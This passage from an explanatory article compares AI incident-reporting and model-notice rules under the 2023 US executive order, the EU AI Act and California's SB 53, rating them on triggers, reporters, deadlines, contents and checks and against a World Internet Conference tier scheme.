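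By late 2026, lawmakers had adopted some of this. California and the EU require reports of incidents that cause certain kinds of harm. The EU also requires notice of large models, but with little of the training detail that Kolt and colleagues wanted. Developers send test results to the AI Office under the EU's Code of Practice, while California receives summaries of internal risk assessments. The EU can fine a provider for a misleading answer to a formal request. The paper did not necessarily influence these rules, since EU lawmakers had largely settled the AI Act by the time it appeared.

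The proposed measures for sharing information beyond governments did not become law. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to share reports with each other or runs a reciprocal scheme. The incident reporting duties mostly do not cover near misses. Companies that report do not get immunity, although the EU's Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The American order of 2023, which predated the paper and is no longer in force, came closest to their first category.

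### Rating the three sets of rules

The five questions about triggers, reporters, deadlines, contents and checks allow a rough comparison. The table rates each set of rules by what officials could learn from it, using these criteria:

- **Trigger.** Strong if a report is due before any harm, on a fact the company cannot easily dispute; partial if only some reports meet that test; weak if none do.
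- **Reporter.** Strong if somebody other than the developer must report the same model or event; partial if another party must report something related; weak if only the developer must report.
- **Deadline.** Strong if the law fixes a date or number of days for every report; partial if it does so for some; weak if it does so for none.
- **Contents.** Strong if officials automatically receive test results or other underlying evidence; partial if they receive it only under a voluntary code; weak if they receive only the company's statement or summary.
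- **Checks.** Strong if officials can demand documents and test the model; partial if they can ask further questions; weak if the law gives them no right to ask.

| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Strong: planned training compute | Partial: compute for notices, actual harm for incidents | Partial: a regular schedule for internal-use summaries, mostly actual harm for incidents |
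| Reporter | Partial: cluster owners also report their hardware | Weak: the provider | Weak: the developer, though the public may report |
| Deadline | Weak: left to a rule that never took effect | Partial: two weeks for notices, none in days for incidents | Partial: 15 days or 24 hours for incidents, but the company can set its own schedule for summaries |
| Contents | Strong: test results and security measures | Partial: a compute estimate by law, test samples under the Code | Weak: a short statement or a summary |
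| Checks | Partial: further questions under the proposed rule | Strong: formal requests and the Commission's own tests | Weak: no right to ask for more |

The US order does well in the table because the table rates the order as it was planned. Officials had collected one round of survey answers by the time the order ended, so in practice it provided much less information than the EU's rules.

The marks should not be added up, because a country that expected companies to be honest but slow would care most about deadlines, while one that expected them to hide things would care most about checks. None of the five questions covers whether a company has to look for incidents, so most incidents could go undetected even under a law that scores well on all five.

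The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing team was led from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has published its own criteria for incident reporting. It asks six yes-or-no questions about each country:

1. Is there an official channel for reports?
2. Does the law require reports?
3. Do the rules explicitly cover near misses or other warning signs?
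4. Do formal arrangements exist for sharing reports among institutions or notifying the public?
5. Have officials published records since 2024 of receiving or handling specific incidents?
6. Have officials responded to incidents listed in public databases?

A country reaches the second-highest tier, A, if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 5 are yes. The top tier, S, also requires formal sharing and a yes to either question 3 or question 6, so a country can reach it without covering near misses. Six of the 24 countries were in these two tiers at the end of August 2026.

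The conference rates countries rather than laws, but its criteria can be applied to the three sets of rules. SB 53 creates a reporting channel and a duty to report, but Cal OES had published no record of handling a specific incident, so California would be in tier B. The EU could reach tier A if a spokesperson's confirmation of OpenAI's wiki report counts as a published record. The American order would rate poorly because it did not cover incidents, even though it would have given officials the earliest notice of new models.

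Governments get credit under these criteria for acting on the reports they receive, which the five questions leave out. They get none for a short deadline or a detailed report, and the conference assesses independent verification under a separate heading. California could reach tier A only if Cal OES published a record of what it did with a report, so collecting more reports would not be enough.
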